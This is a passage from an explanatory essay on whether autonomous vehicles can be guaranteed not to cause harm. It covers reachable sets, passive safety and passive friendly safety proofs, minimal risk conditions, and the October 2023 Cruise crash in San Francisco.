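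The remaining option is a probability distribution over her future positions. The planner can then prefer trajectories with a low risk of collision, but Fraichard points out that it can only minimise the risk, not prove that no collision will occur. He also notes that as the prediction extends further ahead, the distribution spreads out until the probability of her being at any one place is close to zero, whereas under the conservative model she could eventually be anywhere.

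In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a planner that limited the probability of collision still collided in 10% of trials. Such planners can also fail to find any solution as uncertainty builds up over time. The team's own method first calculates the collision probabilities, then confines the planner to regions classed as safe. It had no collisions in the simulation and always found a solution. This is a clear improvement, but simulation results do not prove that the method will always avoid collisions.

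### The argument against a complete guarantee

Fraichard's reasoning about conservative models, together with the limits of onboard sensors, gives an argument in five steps:

1. The vehicle's sensors cover only part of its surroundings, so there may be road users that it has not detected.
2. Other road users choose their own movements, and some can travel as fast as the vehicle or faster.
3. There is no time after which a stopped vehicle is beyond everyone's reach.
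4. To guarantee that no collision will ever occur, the vehicle needs a trajectory that avoids every movement others could make, for an unlimited time.
5. No such trajectory exists, so nobody can give the guarantee.

The limited view is a practical problem too. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions that Waymo reported between October 2023 and April 2024 in which the other road user had been hidden, once by a bus, once by a delivery truck and once by an SUV. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) concludes that a robot with a limited field of view among unknown moving obstacles cannot, in general, be guaranteed to avoid all collisions. Even perfect sensors would not make that guarantee possible, because they would show only where everyone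 is now, and the reachable sets would still grow from those positions.

The claim about stopped vehicles distinguishes roads with traffic from the dead-end alley. A car that has pulled over can still be hit because other vehicles can still move, for example by a truck reversing into it an hour later.

### Reacting instead of committing

Step 4 is the weak point, because a car keeps replanning and so never commits to one endless trajectory. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, observes that a typical urban system executes only about one per cent of each plan.

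In Da's example, an autonomous car is planning to overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane. The slow vehicle might change lanes, so within a few seconds its reachable set fills both lanes, and a planner that avoids the whole set has to brake and stay behind. A human driver can see that this is unnecessary, because the slow vehicle cannot block both lanes at once.

Da therefore has the planner produce a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. Each trajectory must be free of collisions in its own future, but need not be in the others. If two futures look the same until a certain moment, the car must also behave the same in both until its sensors have had time to register the difference. Da proves that a car with such a strategy will not collide within the planning period. One of the listed futures is the real one. At every moment, the car follows a trajectory assigned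 to a future that matches what it has observed so far, and up to that moment this trajectory is identical to the collision-free one assigned to the real future.

This refutes the argument as it stands. Growing reachable sets show that for every fixed trajectory, some movement of other road users would cause a collision, but not that they could hit a car that reacts. Ruling out a guarantee for a reacting car requires a situation in which some movement of others leads to a collision whatever the car does in response.

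### Boxed in

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), in which Mobileye proposed its safety model, defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. It gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road, a situation that occurs every day on motorways. None of the car's actions is absolutely safe, because it can neither stop the others from hitting it nor get away from them.

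Suppose the boxed-in car is about a metre from the car level with it in the next lane, whose distracted driver drifts sideways at about 1 metre per second. The gap closes in one second. If the boxed-in car brakes as hard as it can, at about 8 metres per second squared, it falls back 4 metres in that second. Most cars are longer than that, so the two would still collide, and braking that hard also risks a collision with the car behind. The boxed-in car has no room to accelerate or move sideways. The collision can happen even if its sensors measure everything correctly, so better sensors would not help.

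Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car could avoid ever getting into such a position only by staying in the parking lot, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to it. Another vehicle could still back into the car in the parking lot.

Mathematicians have studied an idealized version of this problem in pursuit games. According to *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (2011), the classical result is that pursuers can catch an evader if and only if it starts inside their convex hull, the area that a rubber band stretched round them would enclose. An evader that starts outside can escape by running directly away. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Surve and colleagues, 2026) proves that surrounding pursuers who are at least as fast as the evader can keep it enclosed whatever it does. If they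 are strictly faster, they can also catch it within a time they can calculate in advance. The players in these games are points that can turn instantly, and ordinary drivers are not trying to catch another car, so the theorems show only that quick reactions are not enough in principle. Distracted drivers matter more in practice because they can cause a crash without meaning to.

Da accepts this limit. The theorem excludes collisions caused solely by another driver's malice, which Da concedes a car cannot rule out by its own efforts. It also covers only the futures on the planner's list. The conclusion in step 5 therefore holds, but the example of the boxed-in car supports it better than the reachable sets do.

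### Four ways to rescue the guarantee

The most natural remedy is to assume that others obey traffic rules, which restrict how they may move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no accidents if all road users keep to the assumptions of their model and respond properly to danger. But the distracted driver has already broken the rules, so the proof does not cover that case. According to Da, planners that rely on legal limits can guarantee that they will not be at fault in a collision, which is different from guaranteeing that none will occur. Nyberg and colleagues prove that their planner avoids hidden road users, provided that those road users obey the rules. These guarantees all depend on how other people behave. Accepting that dependence is often reasonable, since most people do keep to their lanes.

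A map is not enough to guarantee that a car on the street will avoid all collisions. Any stretch of road open to the car is also open to others, and the map does not show what they will do there. A map can show walls and barriers that nobody can cross, and a car locked in a concrete garage may be beyond the reach of traffic. The guarantee is possible for that car as long as the walls hold.

Communication between vehicles could reveal what a vehicle's own sensors miss. For example, a parked van might transmit the position of a child standing behind it. Nyberg and colleagues mention this option if the communication is accessible, but many pedestrians and cyclists will carry no transmitter, and no one can transmit a decision they have not yet made. If everything that moved in an area followed a plan known in advance, the free movement of others would no longer prevent a guarantee. Automated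 forklifts and port vehicles come fairly close to this, since they follow fixed routes on sites that are meant to be clear of unexpected objects. Fraichard reported in 2007 that collisions happened even there, because the vehicles stopped for an intruding object without allowing for its motion. The guarantee on such a site depends on keeping everyone else out, which is impossible on a public road.

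The last proposal is to require only that the probability of a collision stays below some threshold. But according to *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021), a small risk at each moment can add up to a low probability of staying safe in the long run. If the risk is one in a million every second, a car that drives for 1,000 hours has about a 97% chance of at least one collision. If the random disturbances have no upper limit, the probability of eventually entering an unsafe region is 1, according to *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022).

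Limiting the disturbances does not solve this. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) studied systems that receive an independent random disturbance at each step, drawn from a bounded range in which no part has zero probability. They proved that such a system has some chance of staying safe for ever, from at least one starting state, if and only if there is a set of safe states that no permitted disturbance can push it out of. If no such set exists, safety cannot be guaranteed in the worst case, and the chance of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state. Drivers do not act like independent random draws, so the theorem does not apply directly to traffic, but it gives reason to doubt that probabilistic reasoning could guarantee permanent safety where worst-case reasoning cannot.

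A threshold for a single trip is more realistic, but it requires knowing how people behave. One statistical method, conformal prediction, uses recordings of pedestrians to calculate how far they strayed from their predicted paths. For 95% confidence, the planner keeps the car outside a margin wide enough to cover the deviations in about 95% of the recordings. This works only if the next pedestrian is comparable to the recorded ones. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that the car itself can change how pedestrians behave, because people cross differently in front of a slow car and an accelerating one. They therefore widen the margin whenever the car's plan changes, which requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car. The resulting statement of risk is valid for a limited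 period, depends on that limit, and permits some collisions by design.

### What this means for harm through inaction

The example of the boxed-in car does not by itself prove the 2008 claim that nobody can guarantee a vehicle will not cause harm through inaction. If no trajectory would have helped once the neighbouring vehicle began to drift, the car's inaction from then on did not cause the harm.

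A variation on the crash at the red light shows why a car cannot guarantee that it will avoid every collision. A truck approaches a waiting car from behind, and the lane beside the car is empty. The car needs two seconds to pull aside. The truck's driver may carry on without looking up, or may look up one second before impact and swerve into the empty lane. These two futures are identical up to the moment the car must decide, so by Da's condition it must do the same thing in both. If it stays and the truck carries on, its passenger suffers an injury that pulling aside would have prevented. If it pulls aside and the truck swerves, the car has moved into the truck's path, and staying would have been better. A car that never moves unless the new position is provably safe avoids the swerve crash but can still be hit where it stands, which is harm through inaction.

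So no planner can prevent every preventable injury in every future that the assumptions allow. Any particular injury may still have been preventable. If the car detects the truck six seconds away and drivers in that position seldom swerve, pulling aside is probably the better choice, and an engineer can program the car to do it. A manufacturer that fitted no rear sensors could not use the impossibility argument as a defense, because the argument is about all possible crashes together, not about what the car could have done in this one.

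Fraichard responds to this impossibility with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." An engineer who cannot guarantee that a car will never be in a collision may still be able to guarantee that it will be standing still if one happens.

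## Stopping before contact: the guarantee against harm by action

A car that is standing still when a collision happens has not driven into anyone. Benenson, Fraichard and Parent relied on this fact for the positive half of their 2008 claim, in which they argued that a vehicle will not harm by action if it always has a safe trajectory available. They counted a trajectory as safe if the vehicle can physically follow it, if it stays clear of everywhere others could reach under a conservative model, and if it ends with the vehicle stopped.

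The condition that the car end at speed zero makes the conservative model usable again. The disc of positions the woman with the phone could reach keeps growing, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 km/h is at rest after about one second, when the disc has a radius of about 3 metres. The planner only has to keep the car out of the disc until the car stops.

### Why the vehicle keeps moving

The proof is by induction over planning rounds. A parked vehicle has a safe trajectory, which is to stay where it is. Suppose a moving vehicle has a safe trajectory at the start of a round. It follows this trajectory while the planner searches for a new one, starting from where the vehicle will be when the round ends. If the search succeeds, the vehicle switches to the new trajectory. If it fails, the vehicle continues along the old one, which is still safe because the prediction used to plan it covered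 everything other road users could do. Either way, the vehicle starts the next round with a safe trajectory, so it always has one, and nothing can touch it while it is moving.

A vehicle can keep moving even though each of its plans ends in a stop. As with Benenson and Parent's electric car, each new plan postpones the braking, and the vehicle reaches it only if the planner keeps failing to find a replacement. Careful drivers do much the same in fog, driving slowly enough to stop within the road they can see, though they may drive for an hour without having to stop.

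### Braking inevitable collision states

*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* put this rule on a formal footing by changing the definition of an inevitable collision state so that it considers only braking. Let Φ*b* be the set of trajectories on which the vehicle brakes to a standstill from state *s*, and let *t*b be the time at which a trajectory φ*b* reaches that standstill. Then *s* is a braking inevitable collision state if and only if

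∀φ*b* ∈ Φ*b*, ∃*t* ∈ [0, *t*b): φ*b*(*s*, *t*) is a collision state.

From such a state, the vehicle will be in a collision before it stops, however it brakes. A vehicle that stays out of these states is called passively safe, meaning that if a collision happens, the vehicle is at rest. By this definition, a vehicle at rest is always passively safe, even while a truck is hitting it, because its braking time is zero, so it cannot collide before it stops.

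As Fraichard points out, the planner now has to look only a limited time ahead. This limit is the longest braking time among the trajectories it considers. For a car braking at a constant 8 m/s² from 60 km/h, it is about two seconds.

Because the robot in the 2012 paper cannot see everything around it, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi treat every point on the edge of the visible area as a possible road user who may set off in any direction at top speed. They prove that the planner can ignore everything deeper in the hidden area, since anything coming from there has to cross the edge first. They also prove that the planner need not test every way of braking, because one collision-free way is enough to show that a state is safe. Overlooking a safe way to brake can only make the robot more cautious than necessary.

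Their navigation program, PassAvoid, tries a sample of accelerations and steering movements at each time step and keeps those that lead to another passively safe state without a collision. Because the sample could miss every acceptable movement, which would break the guarantee, the program always adds the first step of a braking trajectory that it has already found to be free of collisions. A robot that starts at rest then has at least one acceptable movement at every step, by the same induction as before.

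In one simulation, an object drove towards a robot that had a fixed obstacle behind it. The robot braked, reversed, slowed as it neared the obstacle, and was at rest when the object hit it after seven seconds. In another, 22 objects moved blindly at up to 15 metres per second, and the robot was at rest in every collision. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi concede that PassAvoid sometimes leads the robot into a collision it could have avoided, because the program looks only for the next safe step. If anyone is hurt, this is harm through inaction, which the proof does not rule out. A follow-up by Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues, *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, applied passive safety to planning partial routes towards a goal, which PassAvoid did not attempt.

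### A proof checked by computer

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves passive safety with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The model combines the controller's decisions with the differential equations of the robot's motion. About 85% of the proof steps ran automatically, and most of the others were simple arithmetic that needed some human guidance.

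The model is a loop. In each pass, an obstacle takes any direction and any speed up to a limit. The controller can then always brake at full force. If the robot is already at rest, the controller can keep it there. It can also accelerate the robot along a new curve, but only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. Everything then moves for a short time, and the loop starts again.

"Far enough" means that the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle satisfies

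*d* > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε(*v* + *V*)).

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *b* is the deceleration its brakes are certain to deliver, and *A* is its maximum acceleration. *V* is the highest speed of anything else that moves, and ε is the longest time between consecutive controller decisions.

The first term is the vehicle's braking distance from its present speed, and the second is how far an obstacle can travel while the vehicle brakes. The rest accounts for the ε seconds in which the controller may be unable to react. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates throughout that time, so it travels farther and then has to brake from a higher speed, while the obstacle keeps approaching.

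The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true whatever anyone does. Here the invariant is that, whenever the vehicle is moving,

*d* > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b*.

The invariant holds at the start because the vehicle is at rest. While the vehicle brakes, the distance on the left shrinks by at most *v* + *V* metres per second. The right side shrinks by exactly *v* + *V* metres per second, because *v* falls by *b* every second, so the inequality still holds. When the vehicle accelerates, the distance condition ensures that the invariant will still hold ε seconds later, even in the worst case. The right side is positive whenever the vehicle is moving, so *d* is too, and the vehicle touches nothing until it has stopped.

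Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), brakes at 6 m/s², accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, it takes 1.8 seconds and 9.7 metres to stop. If other road users move at up to 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace, they can cover 3.6 metres in that time, so the car needs about 13.3 metres of clear space. If they move at up to 14 m/s, which is normal for city traffic, they can cover 25.2 metres, and the car needs about 34.9 metres. The other vehicle's motion accounts for most of that distance, so better brakes help mainly by shortening the time in which the other vehicle can approach.

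The condition adds up these distances as if everyone were heading straight for the car. Mitsch and colleagues also verified a less restrictive version, in which the controller may measure how far others are from the car's path. Suppose the parked van from earlier is two metres to the side of that path, and a child could step out from behind it at 2 m/s. The child needs one second to reach the path, so the car may drive at about 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) and still stop in time. That is slow, but many people would drive past a van on a residential street at about that speed.

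An oncoming car is a much bigger problem. One travelling at 14 m/s, three metres from our car's path, could swerve into that path in about 0.2 seconds. To stop in that time, our car could be moving at no more than 0.7 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. An autonomous vehicle that followed this rule on a two-lane road would have to come almost to a halt for every oncoming vehicle. The rule is this restrictive because it assumes only that others keep to a speed limit. Practical systems, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, also assume that drivers usually stay in their lanes.

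A controller that never moves would also satisfy the safety theorem. To show that their controllers are useful, Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that a robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they had to limit how obstacles behave, since an obstacle that can move anywhere can block the robot forever.

### If everyone followed the rule

If every moving object is passively safe, no collisions occur. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi prove this for two robots. Suppose the robots collide. If either was moving when they met, it collided before it had stopped, which contradicts its guarantee. So both were at rest. But two objects at rest do not approach each other, so at most they stopped just as they touched. The argument applies to any pair, so it extends to any number of such robots.

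If everyone in traffic obeyed the first clause of Asimov's law in this strict form, nobody would start a collision, so the clause about inaction would never require anyone to prevent one.

Real traffic does not meet the theorem's condition, and a single exception breaks it. The driver of the truck behind the car at the red light is looking away, so the truck is not passively safe. The car's own guarantee ensures only that the car is at rest when the truck hits it. Careful drivers do not meet the condition either. On a motorway where everyone drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the invariant requires 225 metres between vehicles that brake at 6 m/s², excluding reaction time. The usual two-second gap is 60 metres. Drivers accept it because they reasonably trust that the car in front will not suddenly come towards them, but passive safety does not allow them to rely on this when the only assumption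 about other vehicles is a speed limit.

Replacing all human drivers would not be enough, because pedestrians, who can stop within a step or so, sometimes walk without looking, and cyclists often ride closer to cars than the rule would allow. Each vehicle would also have to assume a value of *V* at least as high as the speed of the fastest road user it could meet.

### When an assumption fails

A wrong value of *V* is perhaps the easiest failure to imagine. In the example above, the car needed 13.3 metres on the assumption that others move at no more than 2 m/s. If an electric scooter approaches at 6 m/s instead, it can cover 10.8 metres in the 1.8 seconds the car may need to stop. The car can travel 9.7 metres in that time, so the two can close a gap of more than 20 metres and collide while the car is still moving.

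The brakes may also deliver less than the proof assumes. Mitsch and colleagues include a factor for how much the road surface may weaken the braking. If a wet road halves the deceleration from 6 to 3 m/s², the distance in the example rises from 13.3 to about 25.4 metres. The car can plan with the lower deceleration when the road is known to be slippery, or it can always assume the worst case and drive as cautiously on a dry road as on ice.

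Grip is hard to know in advance, even on a test track. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes tests of a learned emergency manoeuvre in a production passenger car on a low-adhesion road, where the surface varied even though the team had made it as uniform as possible. The car avoided the collision and kept a larger safety margin than it did with the comparison method. This is encouraging for emergencies in which braking alone is not enough, but the tests covered only one kind of surface and do not provide a value of *b* for a proof.

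A vehicle also never follows its trajectory exactly. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved that a simplified model of the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system, stays close to the planned path. He then checked whether the real software behaved like the model on simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district. The software typically came within 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target position and 0.8 m/s of its target speed. If the car in the example were 0.4 metres further ahead and 0.8 m/s faster than planned, it would need about 15.4 metres to stop instead of 13.3.

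Ishii divided the drives into short stretches. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the software met all the model's conditions and reached its target in 84% of the stretches in a simple simulator, and in 77% in a more realistic one. It never missed the target when it met the conditions. The proof did not apply to the remaining stretches. Most of these probably involved nothing dangerous, but passengers should not rely on a guarantee that lapses in about a fifth of stretches.

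Mitsch and colleagues can also add a margin for error in the vehicle's measured position or speed, as long as the error has a known limit, but no margin covers a child the software has not detected.

The vehicle can check many of the other assumptions as it drives. A runtime monitor compares each measurement with the previous one and tests whether the model allows the change. If it doesn't, for example because an obstacle has moved faster than *V*, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to derive such a monitor from the proof itself, so that it checks the conditions the proof requires. But a monitor may not detect that the brakes are weaker than *b* until the car is braking, when there may no longer be enough room to stop.

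Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to continuous monitoring. *SENTIL* (2026) reports a monitor that checked 60 safety properties on a physical autonomous vehicle during two hours of real-world driving. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, and completed 612,000 rounds of checks, about one every 12 milliseconds. The test does not show that the 60 properties are enough to prevent a collision.

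Monitors can also supervise neural networks, whose decisions are difficult to verify directly. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car in a single highway lane can avoid collisions with a car ahead or behind for a trip of any length, even if its reaction time and braking force vary within limits. From the proof they derived a condition that every action must satisfy. A monitor can replace an action that fails this condition with a fallback, or restrict the network to the best of the actions that pass.

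They also used the condition to search two trained networks for unsafe behaviour and found many examples. Part of the problem was that the simulator used to train the networks did not match the written specification on which the proof was based. A network can therefore perform well in training and still break the assumptions of the proof.

Many systems brake when no acceptable action is left, but only an approved stopping plan ensures that there is room to stop. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks proposed trajectories before the vehicle follows them. If none passes, the vehicle brakes cautiously, but this braking has not passed the same check. In a passively safe design, the vehicle instead follows the rest of its last approved plan, which includes an emergency stop already covered by the safety proof.

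### Hard braking in traffic

Passive safety rules out driving into someone. But hard braking can also be harm by action, because it can endanger the people behind. Mitsch and colleagues' basic controller may brake at full force at any time, and it must do so when the distance condition fails, although gentler braking might be enough. They fixed this in a later version, partly because full braking is uncomfortable for passengers.

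Suppose a van is following 10 metres behind a car, and both are travelling at 10 m/s. The car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 8.3 metres. The van's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. She needs 23.3 metres to stop but has only 18.3, so the van hits the car at about 28 km/h. By then, the car has been at rest for about a fifth of a second, so it satisfies passive safety even though its braking caused the crash. If it had braked at 3 m/s² instead, the van would have stopped about three metres behind it.

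Strictly applied, passive safety would not have let the car drive with a van so close behind it, because the rule treats obstacles behind the car in the same way as obstacles ahead. This makes matters worse, since the car has to brake for the van even if the road ahead is clear. To address this, Mitsch and colleagues propose a variant called passive orientation safety. The car is then responsible only for obstacles within its field of vision, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it can see. Anyone approaching from outside that area is responsible for not hitting the car.

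This removes the need to stop for a tailgater, but it does not protect the tailgater from an unnecessary emergency stop. It also replaces a purely physical condition with a rule about who has to look out for whom.

A vehicle can also be moving at impact without doing any harm by action. If a car is driving at 30 km/h and a truck runs into it from behind at 60 km/h, the car is not passively safe, but its motion has made the collision less severe. If the car had stopped first, the truck would have struck it at a relative speed of 60 km/h instead of 30.

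Being at rest at impact is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having done no harm by action. To also cover braking, a proof would need assumptions about the following driver's reaction time and brakes, and the planner would have to choose a deceleration strong enough for the obstacle ahead and gentle enough for the vehicle behind. Sometimes no such deceleration exists, for example when a child runs out while a van is following two metres behind. The car should still brake, even though this may harm the van's driver. Better planning cannot always prevent this situation, because the van's driver also controls the gap. So the first half of the 2008 claim is sound for driving into people, as long as the assumptions hold, but a vehicle cannot guarantee by itself that its braking will never cause a crash.

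## When a stopped vehicle causes harm

A passively safe car is at rest whenever something hits it, but it may come to rest anywhere. It can stop just beyond a blind bend, or across the path of a heavy truck that is already too close to brake in time. Mitsch and colleagues describe such a robot as free to "go kamikaze", because it can stop where the other party can no longer avoid the collision.

Maček, Vasquez and colleagues raised the same objection in 2009, in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, using the example of a railway. Under passive safety, a vehicle may drive onto the track to reach its goal, because it would have time to stop before a train hit it. But the train may be unable to stop, even if its driver tries. Passive safety therefore leaves most of the burden of avoiding collisions to everyone else. Maček and colleagues wanted a stronger property for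 the SmartTer, a passenger car their Zurich laboratory had equipped to drive itself.

### Leaving others room to stop

The stronger property is called passive friendly safety. It requires that if a collision happens, the vehicle is at rest and the other party had enough time to stop. Let *T*b be the time the vehicle needs to stop, and *T*ob the longest time any other moving object nearby needs to stop. A state is safe if the vehicle has at least one way of braking that stays free of collisions until *T*b + *T*ob. If the vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the slowest-braking truck nearby needs six, the planner has to find a way of braking that stays free of collisions for eight seconds.

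Mitsch and colleagues expressed the extra room as a distance and added the other driver's reaction time. When the vehicle has stopped, the distance *d* to the other party must satisfy

*d* > *V*²/2*b* + τ*V*.

Here *V* is the other party's highest speed, *b* is the deceleration its brakes are certain to deliver, and τ is the longest time its driver takes to react. (In the condition for passive safety, *b* was the deceleration of the vehicle's own brakes.) The first term is the other party's braking distance, and the second is the distance it travels before it starts braking.

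A car at 14 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds travels 21 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, so it needs 35 metres to stop. Passive friendliness requires this distance in addition to the distance for passive safety. The car in the earlier example, driving at 36 km/h among traffic at 14 m/s, needed about 35 metres of clear space to be passively safe, so it needs about 70 metres to be passively friendly as well.

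Reaction time affects the stopping distance more than the brakes do here, and it varies a good deal. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed the research on reaction times for a crash investigation that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with its Californian regulator. In a simple situation, most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. For an unexpected hazard at night, drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds. A 3-second reaction time increases the stopping distance from 35 metres to 56.

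The condition can also be too cautious to be practical. In the earlier example, a van follows a car at 10 m/s. If the van's driver reacts when the car's brake lights come on, a gap of 15 metres is enough. Under the condition, her reaction time starts only when the car has stopped, so the gap would have to be nearly 32 metres. Maček and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest refining it to consider only the objects that would meet the vehicle.

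### Why the proof must cover the other driver

A proof that a vehicle always keeps a certain distance guarantees nothing useful if that distance is too short. Suppose an engineer forgot the reaction time and required only the 14 metres for braking. A theorem prover could confirm that the vehicle always stops with more than 14 metres to spare, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would cover those 14 metres before braking and hit the vehicle at full speed.

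Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove two statements. The first is that the vehicle keeps the required distance whatever others do. The second is that, once the vehicle has stopped at that distance, the other party has at least one way to stop without a collision. Passive safety requires only the first kind of statement, which covers everything others might do, while passive friendly safety also requires showing that a safe action is available to them.

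The two statements need different cautious assumptions about obstacles. To prove passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles change speed and direction instantly, which makes them more dangerous than real traffic. But such an obstacle can also stop instantly, so any distance would leave it room to stop. For the second statement, they therefore used a more realistic obstacle that takes time to slow down.

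A stationary vehicle is always passively safe, but it may not satisfy passive friendly safety. To prove passive friendly safety, Mitsch and colleagues have to assume that the obstacle starts far enough away, because otherwise it might already be too close to stop in time.

The result is more useful on ordinary roads than the theorem that no collisions occur if everyone is passively safe, because it doesn't require other drivers to always be able to stop for whatever might appear. They may come round a corner without looking, as long as they try to stop when they see the vehicle. But passive friendly safety does not exclude harm through inaction, because a driver who never looks can still hit the vehicle. The car waiting at the red light can leave the truck driver 100 metres to stop, which satisfies the condition, and still be struck.

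### The car on the railway

A train at 40 m/s (144 km/h) that brakes at 1 m/s² after 2 seconds travels 80 metres before braking and 800 metres while braking, so it needs 880 metres to stop. Passive safety requires much less distance. A car driving at 30 km/h can stop in about a second, in which time the train covers about 42 metres, so the car could stop on the track with the train less than 50 metres away.

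Long-range lidars on current autonomous vehicles typically reach 200 to 300 metres. A train that appears at 300 metres arrives in 7.5 seconds if it doesn't brake. If the train driver sees the car at that moment and reacts as assumed, the train will still be travelling at about 123 km/h when it hits the car. A car with these sensors therefore can't confirm that a stop on this track would be friendly.

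Driving across is different, because a car needs only a few seconds to clear a single track. The definition requires only one acceptable way of braking, which need not be the hardest. A car already on the rails can keep rolling and brake on the far side, so before it enters the crossing, the planner must establish that there is enough free road beyond the track and that it will stay free. Human drivers learn a similar rule, not to enter a crossing until the exit is clear.

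The planner also needs data that identifies railway tracks, which a map can provide. Crossing lights can warn of trains far beyond the range of the car's sensors. The guarantee then assumes that the lights work, and no plan can help if the car breaks down on the tracks.

Benenson, Fraichard and Parent's 2008 paper mentions a car on a railroad, and these figures show why that example is a problem for a vehicle that is guaranteed only to stop. Under the definitions adopted earlier, a car that drives onto the track and halts there has harmed the people on the train by action, since its own motion put it in their way. If it could still drive off but stays, it is letting itself do harm, like the poisoner who does not warn the victim. Passive friendly safety therefore extends the guarantee against harm by action to collisions that a vehicle causes by where it chooses to stop.

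### Where to stop when the trip cannot continue

When an autonomous vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, in which SAE, an engineering standards body, defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates the requirement. J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. The document is also explicitly not a safety standard.

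The term also leaves unclear whether a car that stops in a lane of moving traffic has reached such a condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), proposed separating the condition a vehicle can attain from the one people should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the best attainable outcome and all that anyone should expect. The same is true if a blizzard blocks the road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can manage, even though the car could physically have reached the shoulder. Under Smith's proposal, the automated driving system has then failed, even if nobody is to blame.

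He defends this floor by arguing that the current definition is close to circular. At level 4 of the SAE scale, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach, any system that can stop always reaches it, and the difference between the levels disappears.

Stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder and driving on are all dangerous. Suppose a car loses a sensor at night, just beyond a bend on a fast road where drivers can see 80 metres ahead. Drivers approaching at 30 m/s who react in 2.5 seconds and brake at 6 m/s² need 150 metres to stop, so if the car halts in its lane, even an attentive driver will hit it at over 100 km/h. Pulling onto the shoulder avoids this, but the car has to move sideways with damaged sensors into a space where a stranded motorist may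 be standing. Driving on for another 200 metres would give following traffic a clear view, but it also extends the time in which the car might miss something ahead.

The distance condition can rule out some stopping places if the car knows how far away others can see it. The condition cannot determine whether the car should make a stop that is dangerous to following traffic or a manoeuvre that is dangerous to someone on the shoulder.

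International rules also leave the choice open. In June 2026, a UN session adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible ways to reach a "mitigation risk condition", a term that avoids the word "minimal". In April, SAE noted that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached this condition in an unsafe place or when a conflict occurred on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under that wording, a car that stopped behind the bend would not have to be reported as a failure.

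### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The most serious known failure of this kind happened because a robotaxi moved again after it had stopped. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 30 km/h and ran over her with its front wheel.

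The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise's report contains Exponent's analysis of why this happened. The software had lost accurate track of the woman just before the impact and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It responded to side impacts by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not treat its position as a valid place to stop. A camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The manoeuvre ended when a wheel slipped because her body was resisting the car's motion. Koopman notes from the same report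 that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

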